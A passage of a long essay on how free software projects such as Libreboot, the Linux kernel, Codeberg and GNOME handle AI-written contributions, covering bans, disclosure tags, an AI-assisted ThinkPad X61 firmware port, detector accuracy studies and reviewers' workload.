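Rowe accepts much of this but, according to OpenNET, concluded that Libreboot should stop holding out because no mass refusal was happening. A supporter of refusal could answer that this reasoning is how such efforts fail, since each project gives in because others have, which gives the next project another reason to do the same.

Some projects seem to be following others. SourceHut acted a month after Codeberg. In *Forbidding generative AI and LLMs on Pepper&Carrot*, Revoy banned AI from a free web comic and its code after seeing many free software projects ban it within a week. On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such policies, listed 22 projects with bans, including the computer emulator QEMU, the browser engine Servo, and Zig. *Slopfree Software Index* also lists OpenJDK, the main free version of Java, which has an interim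 ban on submitting generated content.

These lists overstate support for refusal on principle, because some of the projects on them don't oppose AI itself. Meilisearch, a search engine that advertises AI features, refuses AI-generated content only from outside contributors. The maintainer of another entry on Open Source Says No, a catalogue of add-ons for Claude, banned AI-assisted submissions because too many were coming in. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of 86 major organisations by the analyst firm RedMonk, found that most of those with a formal policy allow AI-assisted contributions. Complete bans tend to come from low-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time.

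Which projects ban AI-written code also matters more to Libreboot than how many do. A ban in coreboot would stop more of that code from reaching Libreboot's firmware by that route, whereas more bans in games and music players would not remove any of it. Codeberg's rule does little to help Libreboot because it exempts established projects with active communities, which other projects tend to build on. SourceHut's exception for copies of Linux limits its rule in the same way.

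Some reasons for refusing don't depend on how many other projects refuse. Refusing AI-written code would reduce Asahi Linux's legal risk even if every other project accepted it. A maintainer of the social network Wafrn, who writes as cyrneko, says the project does not need a consensus and reports no AI-generated patches since it adopted a strict ban. Maintainers cannot always recognise such patches, so they may have missed a few, but the ban seems at least to have deterred people who would have sent them openly.

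### Ronacher's criticism of Codeberg

In *Codeberg Divides*, Armin Ronacher (2026), the creator of the web framework Flask, accepts that Codeberg had every right to make its rule but thinks it chose badly. He objects first to the word "mostly". In a project under active development, people and models keep rewriting each other's code, and Ronacher could not reliably say what share of the code in many of his recent projects came from AI. Moderators therefore have to decide what the rule means. If Codeberg wants no AI at all, Ronacher would prefer a harsher rule. Otherwise, he would prefer specific rules against automated spam and excessive use of resources.

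Codeberg's guidelines partly address this, because moderators can consider a project's history, community and resource use without calculating a percentage. But moderators who do this are applying something close to the specific rules Ronacher asked for, while the clause in the terms sets a different test. Developers who read only the terms could leave unnecessarily, and the guidelines don't firmly promise that they can stay.

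Second, Ronacher argues that a code host is infrastructure and should be predictable and reasonably neutral towards any legal open-source project. Majority votes do not guarantee this, and Ronacher suspects that Codeberg's community will make AI users unwelcome even when they obey the rules. Ronacher wants a European rival to GitHub and fears that Codeberg is settling for being a smaller community with a stronger political identity.

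Codeberg's members may well want that. Codeberg had already banned cryptocurrency-related projects (Posch, 2026, *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*), and its members have never owed every legal project a share of their donations. A project that has to leave can take its code and run the same free hosting software elsewhere. The demand for neutrality would be much stronger against a host that developers could not realistically avoid. The policy's vague wording does cause harm, though, because people already on Codeberg have built their work around it and need to be able to predict what it will allow.

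The blog post *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies* raises a difficulty for any ban. Free licences let people distribute modified versions, so someone whose AI-written patch is rejected can publish it in a fork. A ban therefore takes away nobody's freedom to change the software, but the rejected code may still circulate without the review it would have had upstream.

### The Software Freedom Conservancy's alternative

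The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that supports free software projects, has criticised proprietary AI tools since 2022. In November 2025 it formed a committee on AI whose members, it says, had all come to believe that relying on bans alone was "no longer a good strategic choice" (Software Freedom Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026)). The committee issued fourteen recommendations in June 2026.

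The first recommendation in Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* asks the community to "support, not just tolerate" people who reject AI. The document also backs project leaders with a zero-tolerance policy, but asks them not to shun people who send AI-assisted patches. They should thank the contributor and politely explain why the project won't take the patch, though a form letter is enough. Bradley Kühn, the organisation's policy fellow, said in the discussion under its announcement that projects may even close AI contributions automatically, whether or not the code is good.

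The Conservancy therefore accepts a project's right to refuse AI-written code, but unlike Codeberg and Asahi Linux, it doesn't think refusal can be the whole strategy. It expects proprietary software to be around for decades and sees a danger that free software will fall far behind. If AI can "massively accelerate" an improvement to free software, the Conservancy considers using even a proprietary model an appropriate compromise. Rowe makes an exception for reverse-engineering blobs for much the same reason.

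It also asks contributors to state which AI system they used, which version, and how it helped. This disclosure would help projects that refuse AI, which otherwise have to guess, but a strict ban discourages it. Under Asahi Linux's rule, contributors who admit using AI get a warning they might have avoided by hiding it. When someone in the discussion asked how a project could ever be certain that no AI was used, one critic of the Conservancy replied that projects can't be certain that a contributor hasn't copied an employer's code either. They state what they expect, trust people, and remove those who break that trust. SourceHut enforces its rule in much the same way. This approach is a fair answer to the objection that a ban is pointless if nobody can detect every violation.

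Most of the hostile replies attacked the idea of compromise itself. Kühn had compared AI users to the Apple and Microsoft users of the 1990s, whom free software activists had treated cruelly and driven away. Kühn also pointed out that the GNU project would have no compiler or text editor if its founder, Richard Stallman, had boycotted all proprietary tools. Critics answered that a programmer who uses a language model submits code the model wrote, while working on a MacBook puts none of Apple's code into the project. Everyone who takes in the project's code then receives the model's output, including people who would never have used the model. The history of GNU supports using a proprietary tool to write free software, but it has little bearing on whether to accept code that the tool has written.

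## The case for judging the code and the contributor, whatever the tool

Some developers would accept code written by a language model on the same terms as any other code. FRRouting, a free program that runs on network routers, chose this approach in early 2026. *AI disclosure* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes FRRouting developer Christian Hopps, who explained that the project already reviews and approves every change before merging it. Hopps reasoned that a submission is either good enough or it isn't, so the use of AI should not affect the decision.

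A correct fix works equally well whoever wrote it, and a bad one may stop a laptop from starting even if a person typed every line. Free software projects have never known much about how their contributors work. Someone may spend a month on a patch or throw it together late at night, and projects review patches partly because they can't tell which. A ban on AI rejects correct fixes if a model wrote them, even if they would pass review.

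This argument does not depend on models writing good code. If they write bad code, reviewers will reject more of it. But a model cannot take responsibility for a fault that appears two years later, so a named person has to answer for the patch.

This view leaves some objections unanswered. SourceHut's complaint about electricity use applies even to a perfect patch, so a reviewer who judges only the code and its contributor will never consider it. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, would probably accept that omission. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post very critical of him, quotes a 2011 interview in which he called ethics "something private" and objected to people using it to tell others what to do.

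Carpenter agreed with Hopps about code but not about documents, where the case for ignoring the tool is weaker because nobody can test the result. He wanted authors to disclose their use of AI in technical standards, which may end up in contracts or patent disputes.

Debian, a large Linux distribution, voted to allow AI-assisted contributions with optional disclosure, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that also develops free software, focuses more on contributors and now explicitly requires them to understand the code they submit. It says it wants high-quality tools, not just more lines of code in less time.

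### The Linux kernel's rules after October 2026

Linux kernel developers have worked out this approach in the most detail. In November 2025, Torvalds wrote of AI, "It's just another tool, guys" (Brown 2027, in *Zack's Kernel News*). He conceded that AI might make problems more subtle, but did not think the problems were new.

At that year's Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting, the kernel's leading developers agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting rules called for an "Assisted-by" tag in a patch's description, which stays in the project's history. At first the tag named the AI tool and model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*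 reduced it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming products gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information.

Most people ignored the tag. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, found it on 706 changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He wrote on the kernel mailing list that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected in the July discussion that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas of the kernel.

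The figures for Linux 7.3 were only slightly better. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%, carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Contributors who use models may still write most of their patches by hand, but that doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use because they feared a backlash.

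On 8 October 2026, the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the tag. The developer Sasha Levin sent a patch to remove it the next day, and this time Kroah-Hartman supported the removal. As of 16 October, kernel maintainers had not yet merged the patch, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

### What contributors must still do

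Contributors are still expected to disclose their use of AI if the tag is dropped. Linux's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which Levin's patch leaves unchanged, ask them to explain where a patch came from if a tool created a meaningful part of it. They should name the tool, say which parts it affected and describe how they tested the result. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. Spelling corrections, automatic renaming and similar small jobs are exempt.

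The Summit suggested that contributors put this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. Unlike the tag, a cover letter is not stored in each change's description, so anyone who later wants to filter out AI-written code will have less information. LPAR objects that the change will make it harder to find out whether AI caused a serious defect.

Each patch also needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally make the statement. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

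The certificate covers the right to submit code, and someone could sign it truthfully without understanding any of the patch. The guidelines therefore also require contributors to understand their entire submission and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review.

The kernel's guidelines don't ban AI-assisted patches, but they let each maintainer decide how to treat them. A maintainer may handle such a patch like any other, ask for extra testing, put it behind human-written work in the queue or reject it outright. A contributor's AI-assisted patch may therefore be considered on its merits in one part of the kernel but refused in another.

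Maintainers want to know whether a model helped write a patch even if they have nothing against AI. One of them wrote on the kernel mailing list that the statistics didn't matter, but that knowing a model had helped would affect "how do I review this patch". This is sensible because a reviewer can't check every line with equal care, and people and models tend to make different mistakes. But it also departs from the simplest version of the argument, in which the tool makes no difference.

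### Is a language model like a compiler?

Torvalds cares less than many of his maintainers about which tool a contributor uses. When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued in October that the kernel still needed to set expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers and write his patches in assembly language. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and assembly language is a readable form of those instructions. According to Linux Stans, Torvalds also told Pinchart to write his commit messages without a text editor.

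Levin had made the comparison more politely in 2025. According to the Linux news site LWN, he called a language model a kind of advanced compiler and recalled that some programmers had once sneered at higher-level languages because "real developers" did that work themselves.

The history is a fair warning against dismissing a new tool, but the comparison with compilers fails in two ways. The kernel's rules require contributors to read and defend what a language model produces. Nobody expects that for a compiler's output, because compilers follow exact rules and seldom get them wrong. Model-written code also stays in the kernel, where other people will have to maintain it, whereas a compiler's output can be generated again.

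Torvalds's own experience also supports this. He began using a model on the kernel only in October, after months of using one on a separate project, and now doesn't want to work without it. According to LWN's Summit report, as quoted by LPAR, he needed six months to set up the tool so that it stopped giving bad responses. He ends every session with a clean-up pass in which the model checks, among other things, that comments match the code. The pass takes a couple of hours, which is more work than a free account allows.

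Corbet asked whether this would shut out promising newcomers. Torvalds replied that kernel development is only for serious developers, and that being serious includes having the resources to take part. That requirement is hard to reconcile with judging contributors regardless of their tools. A student with no money can write a good patch, and under the kernel's rules it should count as much as one from an engineer with a corporate AI subscription.

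### AI as a reviewer

The kernel project also uses an AI system called Sashiko to review patches automatically, including handwritten ones. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that in August the developer Jakub Kicinski announced a budget for using Meta's language models for these reviews. Several leading models check each patch, to help filter out nonexistent faults that one of them reports.

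*The Tag They Had to Invent*, by Cafe Bedouin, cites Sashiko's published results, in which it finds 53.6% of the bugs that human reviewers missed and developers later had to fix. That would be a large gain, but the percentage does not show how many false alarms reviewers have to read. AI review has already changed the kernel's workload. TNW reports that when Torvalds announced a large test version in August, he said that many of its fixes came from AI reviews and that this was the new normal.

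Using AI to find faults is less controversial than using it to write code, and even SourceHut allows it. But if one model writes a patch and another reviews it, the contributor's sign-off may be the only human judgement the patch receives before a maintainer sees it.

### The ThinkPad X61 port

Coreboot and EDK2, which Libreboot builds on, also accept contributions made with AI. Rowe's example of acceptable AI use describes one such contribution to coreboot.

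Arthur Heymans had wanted for years to run coreboot on the ThinkPad X61. Its northbridge, which connects the processor to the memory, and its southbridge, which handles slower devices such as disks and USB, resemble chips that coreboot already supported on the X200. But no documentation had leaked for the X61's generation, so a port required reverse engineering. Other developers had tried and failed to produce a working one.

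In March 2026 Heymans tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a copy of the X61's firmware downloaded from the internet. The results looked good enough to justify buying the laptop.

Before analysing the firmware in depth, Heymans recorded how the machine behaved under it. Heymans used standard coreboot tools to read nearly all of the two chips' registers, the small storage locations through which software controls hardware. Heymans also saved the tables that describe the laptop's devices to the operating system, and the state of the embedded controller and the sound chip. If memory later failed to start or USB stopped working, Heymans could compare the new values with these known good ones.

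Heymans then split the firmware image into its separate modules and gave the AI agent two programs for studying compiled code, Ghidra and radare2. Ghidra, which can reconstruct an approximation of the original source, worked better on the memory initialisation module, which seemed to come from Intel and was probably written in C. The agent often had more success with radare2 on the older style of code around that module. The agent could run both programs from the command line, so Heymans did not have to operate Ghidra by hand and pass on the results.

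The model needed constant guidance during the port. The blog post first claims that two prompts were enough and that the port worked at the first attempt while Heymans was at the gym, but the next section calls this "a complete lie". Heymans wrote down more than 20 points on which the model had needed correcting, lost the paper, and reconstructed some of them from memory.

Several concerned facts about the hardware. The firmware has to read a small chip on each memory module describing it, but on the X61 this chip shares a connection with another, and only one of them is visible at a time. The description is hidden once an operating system is running. The memory controller supports speeds of 533 and 666 million transfers per second, not 666 and 800, so the code has to interpret its registers accordingly. The model also looked in the wrong register for the speed of the processor's connection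 to the northbridge.

Other mistakes were easier to make and harder to notice. The model often used the wrong size when reading or writing a register. Writing 32 bits to a 16-bit register can overwrite the next 16 bits, which may control something unrelated. The model also confused coreboot's way of recording one memory timing with Intel's. The firmware contained at least three versions of the memory initialisation, one probably a stripped-down copy for recovery, and the model kept mixing them up.

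Heymans flashed the code to the laptop and found many of the faults by comparing traces and register values, as a developer would without AI. Deep knowledge of the X60 and the X200, the models before and after the X61, was crucial. Heymans also adapted libgfxinit, coreboot's free code for starting the display, and corrected more mistakes while submitting the work to coreboot. coreboot's *Lenovo X200 / T400 / T500 / X301 / X61 common* now gives installation instructions for the X61.

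Heymans thought that porting the whole platform without AI might have taken three to six months, more time than he could give to a hobby. Hailfinger (2014), in *Thinkpad X61*, had told a coreboot user that an experienced developer would need 6 to 12 months of full-time work to support the chipset, even with full documentation, and that a beginner might need four years of spare time. Heymans described the finished port on 4 June 2026, about three months after he started experimenting. AI presumably reduced the hours of work more than the number of calendar months.

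This is one case, reported by the person who did the work. But Heymans had little reason to invent the model's failures, and they make the account more convincing. The account is good evidence for Rowe's condition that a developer who understands the subject must control the process. It does not support the idea that a beginner could have done the same, because a beginner would not have known that 800 was the wrong memory speed.

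### Why reverse engineering suits AI agents

Before anyone can test a new feature, somebody has to decide what it should do. Reverse engineering starts with firmware that already works, so an agent can guess what it does, write code based on that guess, compare the result with the original and try again. A wrong guess does little harm if the comparison exposes it.

Memory initialisation is a good example. OSFC's *Teaching an Old SoC New Tricks*, a talk description from the Open Source Firmware Conference, lists the steps. The firmware reads the characteristics of the memory chips, calculates settings that suit all of them and writes these to many registers. It then runs tests, known as training, to find the right signal delays. The lack of documentation put most coreboot developers off even trying to replace Intel's programs for this. For much of the process, developers can check a replacement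 by recording what the original writes to each register and comparing it with what the replacement writes.

The check has limits. Training depends on the signals in an actual machine, so two correct programs may settle on slightly different delays. Recorded values also cover only the memory modules and settings that somebody tried, so code that matches the original on one X61 can still fail on another with different memory. An oversized write to a register may do damage that nobody notices for months. Competent developers know to test for such things, which is another reason Heymans's experience mattered.

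This work can also be sped up without AI. Mate Kukri, one of Libreboot's larger contributors, has given coreboot free memory initialisation for Intel's Bay Trail chips, which are more than ten years old. August (2026) reports in *Coreboot Hikes The Bay Trail To DRAM Initialization* that Kukri used a processor emulator called Unicorn and SerialICE, which runs the original firmware in an emulator and passes its commands on to real hardware. August's account does not mention AI. The earlier attempts on the X61 had also used SerialICE, so the tool alone did not guarantee success. A model that can read the firmware's code may be most useful in combination with SerialICE's recordings.

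The same approach works outside firmware. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware*, Schaller (2026) describes using AI on a Plustek 8200i film scanner, bought in the belief that Linux supported it. Schaller could scan the same negative with two drivers and compare the pictures. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of video games. They can compare the rebuilt program with the original.

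This gives Rowe a practical reason to treat reverse-engineered code more leniently than other AI-written code, as with the suspected AI work on Kaby Lake. But the comparison shows only that the new code behaves like the old, not whether code derived from a manufacturer's firmware is legally free.

### Can reviewers tell who understands the code?

Holding a contributor responsible for a patch means little if nobody can tell whether they understand it. The patch itself used to give reviewers some evidence, because anyone who sent plausible memory initialisation code had probably spent months working with the hardware. Now a model can produce equally plausible code for someone who has never read the manual, and that person can still sign off on the patch and promise to maintain it.

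The kernel's guidelines encourage maintainers to request a fuller explanation if they have doubts, but a contributor can paste the request into a chatbot and send back its answer. Questions about practical work are more revealing, such as which machine the contributor used for testing, what went wrong on it and how they found the cause. Heymans could have answered these in great detail. A model could invent answers too, but other people who own the same laptop can try to reproduce what they describe.

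Dishonest contributors will hide their use of AI, as they would under a ban. One developer on the kernel mailing list answered, much as defenders of bans do, that the work depends on trust and that maintainers will demand more from people who deceive them. This is a good answer for contributors who plan to stay, but someone who wants a single patch accepted, perhaps to mention it in a job application, has much less trust to lose.

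Judging contributors by reputation also favors people who already have one. Heymans had contributed to coreboot for years, so its reviewers had good reason to believe that he understood the X61 code. A newcomer with an equally good patch lacks that record and may find fewer people willing to help. At the Summit, according to Linux Stans, the developer Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag. Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Torvalds went further. According to LWN, as quoted by LPAR, he said it was time to make contributing harder for new people and to stop teaching them how.

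All of these checks take reviewers' time, while contributors can generate another patch with very little effort. A project that judges every patch on its merits therefore needs people to do this work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer has already stepped down from the kernel's memory-management code because of the volume of AI slop.

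Libreboot can leave much of this review to others. By the time it takes in the X61 port, coreboot's reviewers have examined the code and dealt with its contributor. Rowe has no such help when a stranger sends a patch directly to Libreboot, and may not own the laptop needed to test it.

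## Whether a small project can keep AI-written code out

Rowe ended the October ban partly because, according to OpenNET, Libreboot could not remove AI-written code without forking coreboot and EDK2, which it lacked the resources to do. The reports don't estimate how much work this would take, but the size of coreboot's September release gives a rough idea. OpenNET's *Выпуск Coreboot 26.09, открытой альтернативы проприетарным прошивкам* (2026) counts 1,251 changes from 112 developers in that release, and Libreboot 26.10 probably contains most of them.

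### Asking contributors and their AI agents

A small project can write a ban into an AGENTS.md file in a few minutes. A typical example is the *AGENTS.md* (2025) of Liminix, a project that makes an operating system for home routers. It tells language models to refuse any help with the project, including debugging and documentation, and asks developers to switch the model off. An agent may follow the file and decline the task, but Liminix otherwise relies on reviewing contributions and may ask people to affirm that a human wrote them.

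Nobody has to obey such a file in a private copy. In *I have made some progress on the PowerPC port*, a discussion among developers of the free operating system Haiku, one participant pointed out that AGENTS.md is not a licence and has no legal force. Anyone may change Haiku with any tool and share the result, as long as they don't submit it to Haiku. If Haiku put the rule in its licence, it would stop being open source. Libreboot couldn't enforce its ban in private copies either. Somebody could delete the file from a copy of lbmk, have an agent write a patch and submit it as their own work.

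Coreboot has its own AGENTS.md, adopted along with a policy on AI code review, according to OpenNET. Agents must mark their comments "[AI-generated]" and may not set review flags or start actions in Gerrit.

A stricter option is to accept patches only from invited people. Saunders reports that some projects have closed to the public while they decide what to do about AI, and that LibreOffice hopes never to do the same. But invited developers can still use AI, and the project loses newcomers. In coreboot 26.09, 28 of the 112 developers were first-time contributors.

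### Relying on labels

Some AI agents label the commits (recorded changes) they make. Claude Code, for example, can add a line that names Claude as co-author. Searching for such lines takes almost no effort. A list by szpp7xxeue, a user of the software directory AlternativeTo, includes repo-slopscore, a free program that checks up to 5,000 commits for visible traces of AI. That is enough to cover several coreboot releases.

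A label is good evidence that somebody used AI, but its absence is little evidence that nobody did. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an index of more than 180 million code repositories. They combined several methods and found 850,157 commits made with Claude Code. Searching only for its bot account would have found 28,154, or 3.3%. They also found GitHub Copilot configuration files in 92,276 projects, but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

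Developers can also remove the labels. Claude Code lets them replace its label with any text, and Cursor, another coding tool, lets them turn its label off. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that labels can disappear when a project combines several commits into one before merging them. Now that the Linux kernel's leading developers have agreed to drop their tag, Libreboot can't expect its upstream projects to keep better records than the kernel does.

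### Detecting AI-written code automatically

Without labels, somebody has to examine each change. At an assumed ten minutes per change, screening coreboot 26.09 would take about 208 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work. Four releases that size a year would take over 800 hours, and screening EDK2 and the two coreboot forks that Libreboot uses would add to that. Ten minutes is enough to read a small fix but not the code for a new laptop, and the reader would still be guessing whether AI wrote it.

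A detection program could narrow the search. If a fifth of the changes were AI-written, and a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would find about 225 AI-written changes, miss 25 and wrongly flag about 50. These rates are assumptions because there seem to be no measurements for coreboot, and recent studies suggest they are far too optimistic.

For *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects. They used signatures to identify the commits made by five AI agents, then removed the signatures and tested whether detectors could still identify those commits. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test. The best detector found half of these, but only a third of the commits it flagged came from an agent. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the "human" commits could include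 unlabelled AI-written code.

*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whole files instead of commits and counted a file as AI-involved if a model had written any part of it. When set to flag 1% of human-written files by mistake, its detector caught about 48% of the AI-involved files. DroidDetect, a detector from 2025, caught 36% in the same test.

Applied to coreboot 26.09, these rates would give roughly the following results. The row for Xu and colleagues treats each change as one file.

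| Detector | Assumed AI share | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 20% | 225 | 25 | 50 |
| Horikawa and colleagues | 20% | 124 | 126 | 63 |
| Horikawa and colleagues | 5.9% | 37 | 37 | 74 |
| Xu and colleagues | 20% | 121 | 129 | 10 |

Both detectors would probably do worse on coreboot. Horikawa and colleagues found that most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, while a typical human one had 10. When they compared commits of similar size and looked only at the code, the detector could barely distinguish Claude Code's work from a human's. A contributor could therefore avoid detection by shortening the message, and a careful developer who explains a fix at length could be falsely accused. The same detector caught only 2.4% of Claude Code's commits when its training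 data included none from that agent, so it could miss nearly all commits from a new agent.

The detector from Xu and colleagues wrongly flagged less than 1% of 19,445 files from before 2022. But it performed poorly where a model had filled gaps in a person's code, which many patches to existing firmware resemble. It also relied heavily on comments. A simpler version caught 47% of AI-involved files, but only 21% without the comments. Xu and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what users should expect.

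Some earlier results looked better because the tests were easier. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov et al., 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which detectors scored above 80%. It then tested detectors trained on programming exercises on other kinds of software. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.63 on familiar material to about 0.2 on the other software. None of the detectors trained for the study beat random guessing over the whole test. Firmware, with its long sequences of register settings, resembles programming exercises even less than that software does.

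It can be hard to show that code was wrongly flagged as AI-generated. Horikawa and colleagues describe a case in which a media player's maintainer closed a contribution of 8,770 added lines, judging it probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no signature, and it was impossible to tell from the available evidence who was right. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using detectors to decide which commits to review first, not to label commits as AI-generated.

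### Reverting single changes

Reverting a change is straightforward if Rowe knows it is AI-written, as with the thinkpad_acpi support. The difficulty is the number of patches Libreboot would have to maintain. In the example with the assumed rates, reverting everything the detector flagged would add about 275 patches after a single coreboot release, and about 50 of them would undo human work. Other developers would build on the code Libreboot had removed, so more of the patches would stop applying with every update.

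Some reverts would also remove hardware support, such as Heymans's port to the ThinkPad X61. Security fixes are a harder case, because reverting an AI-written fix brings back the vulnerability. Even a fix that a person wrote may begin with an AI-assisted bug report. Saunders writes that such reports are becoming more common and that ignoring them would not benefit LibreOffice's users.

### Freezing an old version

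Libreboot could instead stay on a version of coreboot from before AI-written code became common. Rowe wouldn't need a way to detect AI-written code, but would have to choose a date. Horikawa and colleagues end their pre-AI period on 29 June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot. The first contribution from a coding agent in the data they used came on 24 December 2024. A freeze in mid-2021 would exclude nearly all AI-written code, along with more than five years of other work. Freezing in late 2024 would keep more hardware support, but also any code developers had already copied from chatbots.

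A project that freezes its copy of coreboot falls further behind with every release. A copy frozen just before 26.09 would lack support for 26 more mainboards and a set of security improvements. Coreboot's developers had audited the code that reads outside data, because a malformed file can make firmware without proper checks read memory it shouldn't. They added size and boundary checks to the code that draws images and reads the flash chip's contents. Coreboot also now stops the boot if it fails to set up System Management Mode, in which the processor runs firmware code with more privileges than the operating system. OpenNET describes the audit as preventive and does not mention any attacks.

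Rowe could copy such fixes into the frozen version, but somebody would have to find them among the 1,251 changes, check who wrote them and adapt them to older code. If a model had written one, Libreboot would have to write its own fix, and the frozen version would then be a fork.

### Maintaining a fork

A fork would let Rowe choose which changes to take from coreboot, but Rowe would still have to work out which of them a model had written.

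A fork that took no upstream changes would not have to screen them for AI-written code, but its own developers would have to do all the work. Coreboot's 112 developers made 1,251 changes in the release, or about 11 each. Five people at that rate would make about 56, and they would also have to maintain EDK2.

A small group can maintain a fork that supports less hardware. The 15h.org project does this for a few old AMD boards, and Rowe wrote in October that with its fork "these boards actually work for the first time". Someone could probably do the same for a handful of old ThinkPads, starting from the 2021 version of coreboot. Rowe's claim is convincing for the hundreds of machines that Libreboot supports today, but not for every possible set of machines. A version for a few laptops might satisfy people who object strongly to AI, but it wouldn't help someone with a recent Chromebook.

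### Rules that nobody can enforce

Some developers think a ban is worth having even if people can evade it. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, proposes a ban on using language models to create or modify anything submitted to GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux. Contributors might have to prove that they had complied, and could be banned for trying to get around the rule. Asked how GNOME would enforce this, Petridis answers, "You can not." The purpose is to shape social norms by making clear what behaviour the project wants. Petridis argues that GNOME depends on volunteers who enjoy working together, and that reviewing chatbot output for free will not attract new ones.

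SourceHut relies on its users' honesty in much the same way. A written policy also saves maintainers from arguing over each rejection. However, Petridis's draft guidelines for judging submissions don't quite match the ban. They require contributors to explain their changes, know the problem area and fix the underlying fault. A developer who used a model but understood everything it wrote could meet all of these requirements, so in practice reviewers might enforce something close to the Linux kernel's rules.

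KDE, another Linux desktop project, tried a milder rule. In *KDE and AI, and you, and me*, Nate Graham (2026) recounts that KDE's developers agreed they did not want the flood of AI slop they were receiving, but were less sure how to handle it. Graham drafted guidelines that would let maintainers ignore or close such submissions, and the first reactions were mostly positive. *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned* (Mills, 2026) reports that the draft allowed AI-generated code if the contributor fully understood it and nobody could tell it from human work. Reviewers could apply that rule without a detector, because code that looked human would be acceptable anyway.

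The draft still caused a serious dispute. It followed a conference talk that proposed an "AI-native KDE". Slashdot's *KDE and GNOME Developers Ponder How to Handle AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) describes a discussion that quickly became heated. Moderators banned two outsiders and closed the thread on 23 September. A group called KDE for People wanted a strict ban instead, as Wallen reports in *KDE for People Initiative Calls for AI Ban in Plasma*, although Graham said that hardly any of its petition's signers contributed to KDE. *On the AI RFC* (Day, 2026) describes considerable fallout at GNOME from a formal proposal for an AI policy, which its author eventually withdrew.

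Rowe can set Libreboot's rules without a vote, so a ban would probably cause less conflict there. The ban might well influence people who send patches to Libreboot and want to stay on good terms with its maintainers, but most of coreboot's developers have no such reason to care about Libreboot's rules.

### Projects that have kept their bans

Several projects have kept a ban while relying on upstream code that a model may have written. *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026) lists seven Linux distributions with explicit bans, and Gloor confirmed on 30 November that the list was still accurate. Gentoo bans any content created with the help of AI language tools, and Chimera Linux bars contributors it catches using them. The list also includes Pop!_OS and Nura, a phone system formerly called postmarketOS. All seven depend on the Linux kernel, which accepts AI-assisted patches.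 Asahi Linux, which has a total ban, also depends on the kernel.

These bans cover contributions to the distribution, but not all the software it distributes. Gloor writes that Linux users cannot avoid AI-written code entirely. They can reduce it in places by choosing different components. For example, Gentoo users can start services with OpenRC, which bans AI-written contributions, instead of systemd, which does not. Libreboot has no ready substitute of this kind for coreboot.

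Projects that write their own operating system, including the kernel, can apply a ban to much more of their code. NetBSD presumes that code from a language model is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. Haiku and Redox OS have restrictions too. Libreboot is closer to Gentoo because it mostly assembles and distributes other people's firmware. Like Gentoo, it could have kept its ban on AI-written code in direct contributions without forking any upstream project.

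## Whether AI contributions cost volunteer maintainers more than they save

A ban that nobody can fully enforce may still be worth having if it saves maintainers enough work. According to OpenNET, Rowe writes in the essay that most AI-generated patches are poor and that maintainers burn out after hours of checking pointless or faulty ones. OpenNET reports no figures for Libreboot, but some larger projects have published theirs, and researchers have studied thousands of pull requests (proposed changes that a project can merge or reject).

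### Minutes to write, hours to review

Writing a patch used to take enough effort to limit how many a project received. With an AI agent, someone can now produce one in a few minutes without reading the project's code. The reviewer still has to find out whether the problem is real, whether the patch solves it and what else it might break.

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, a free database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours.

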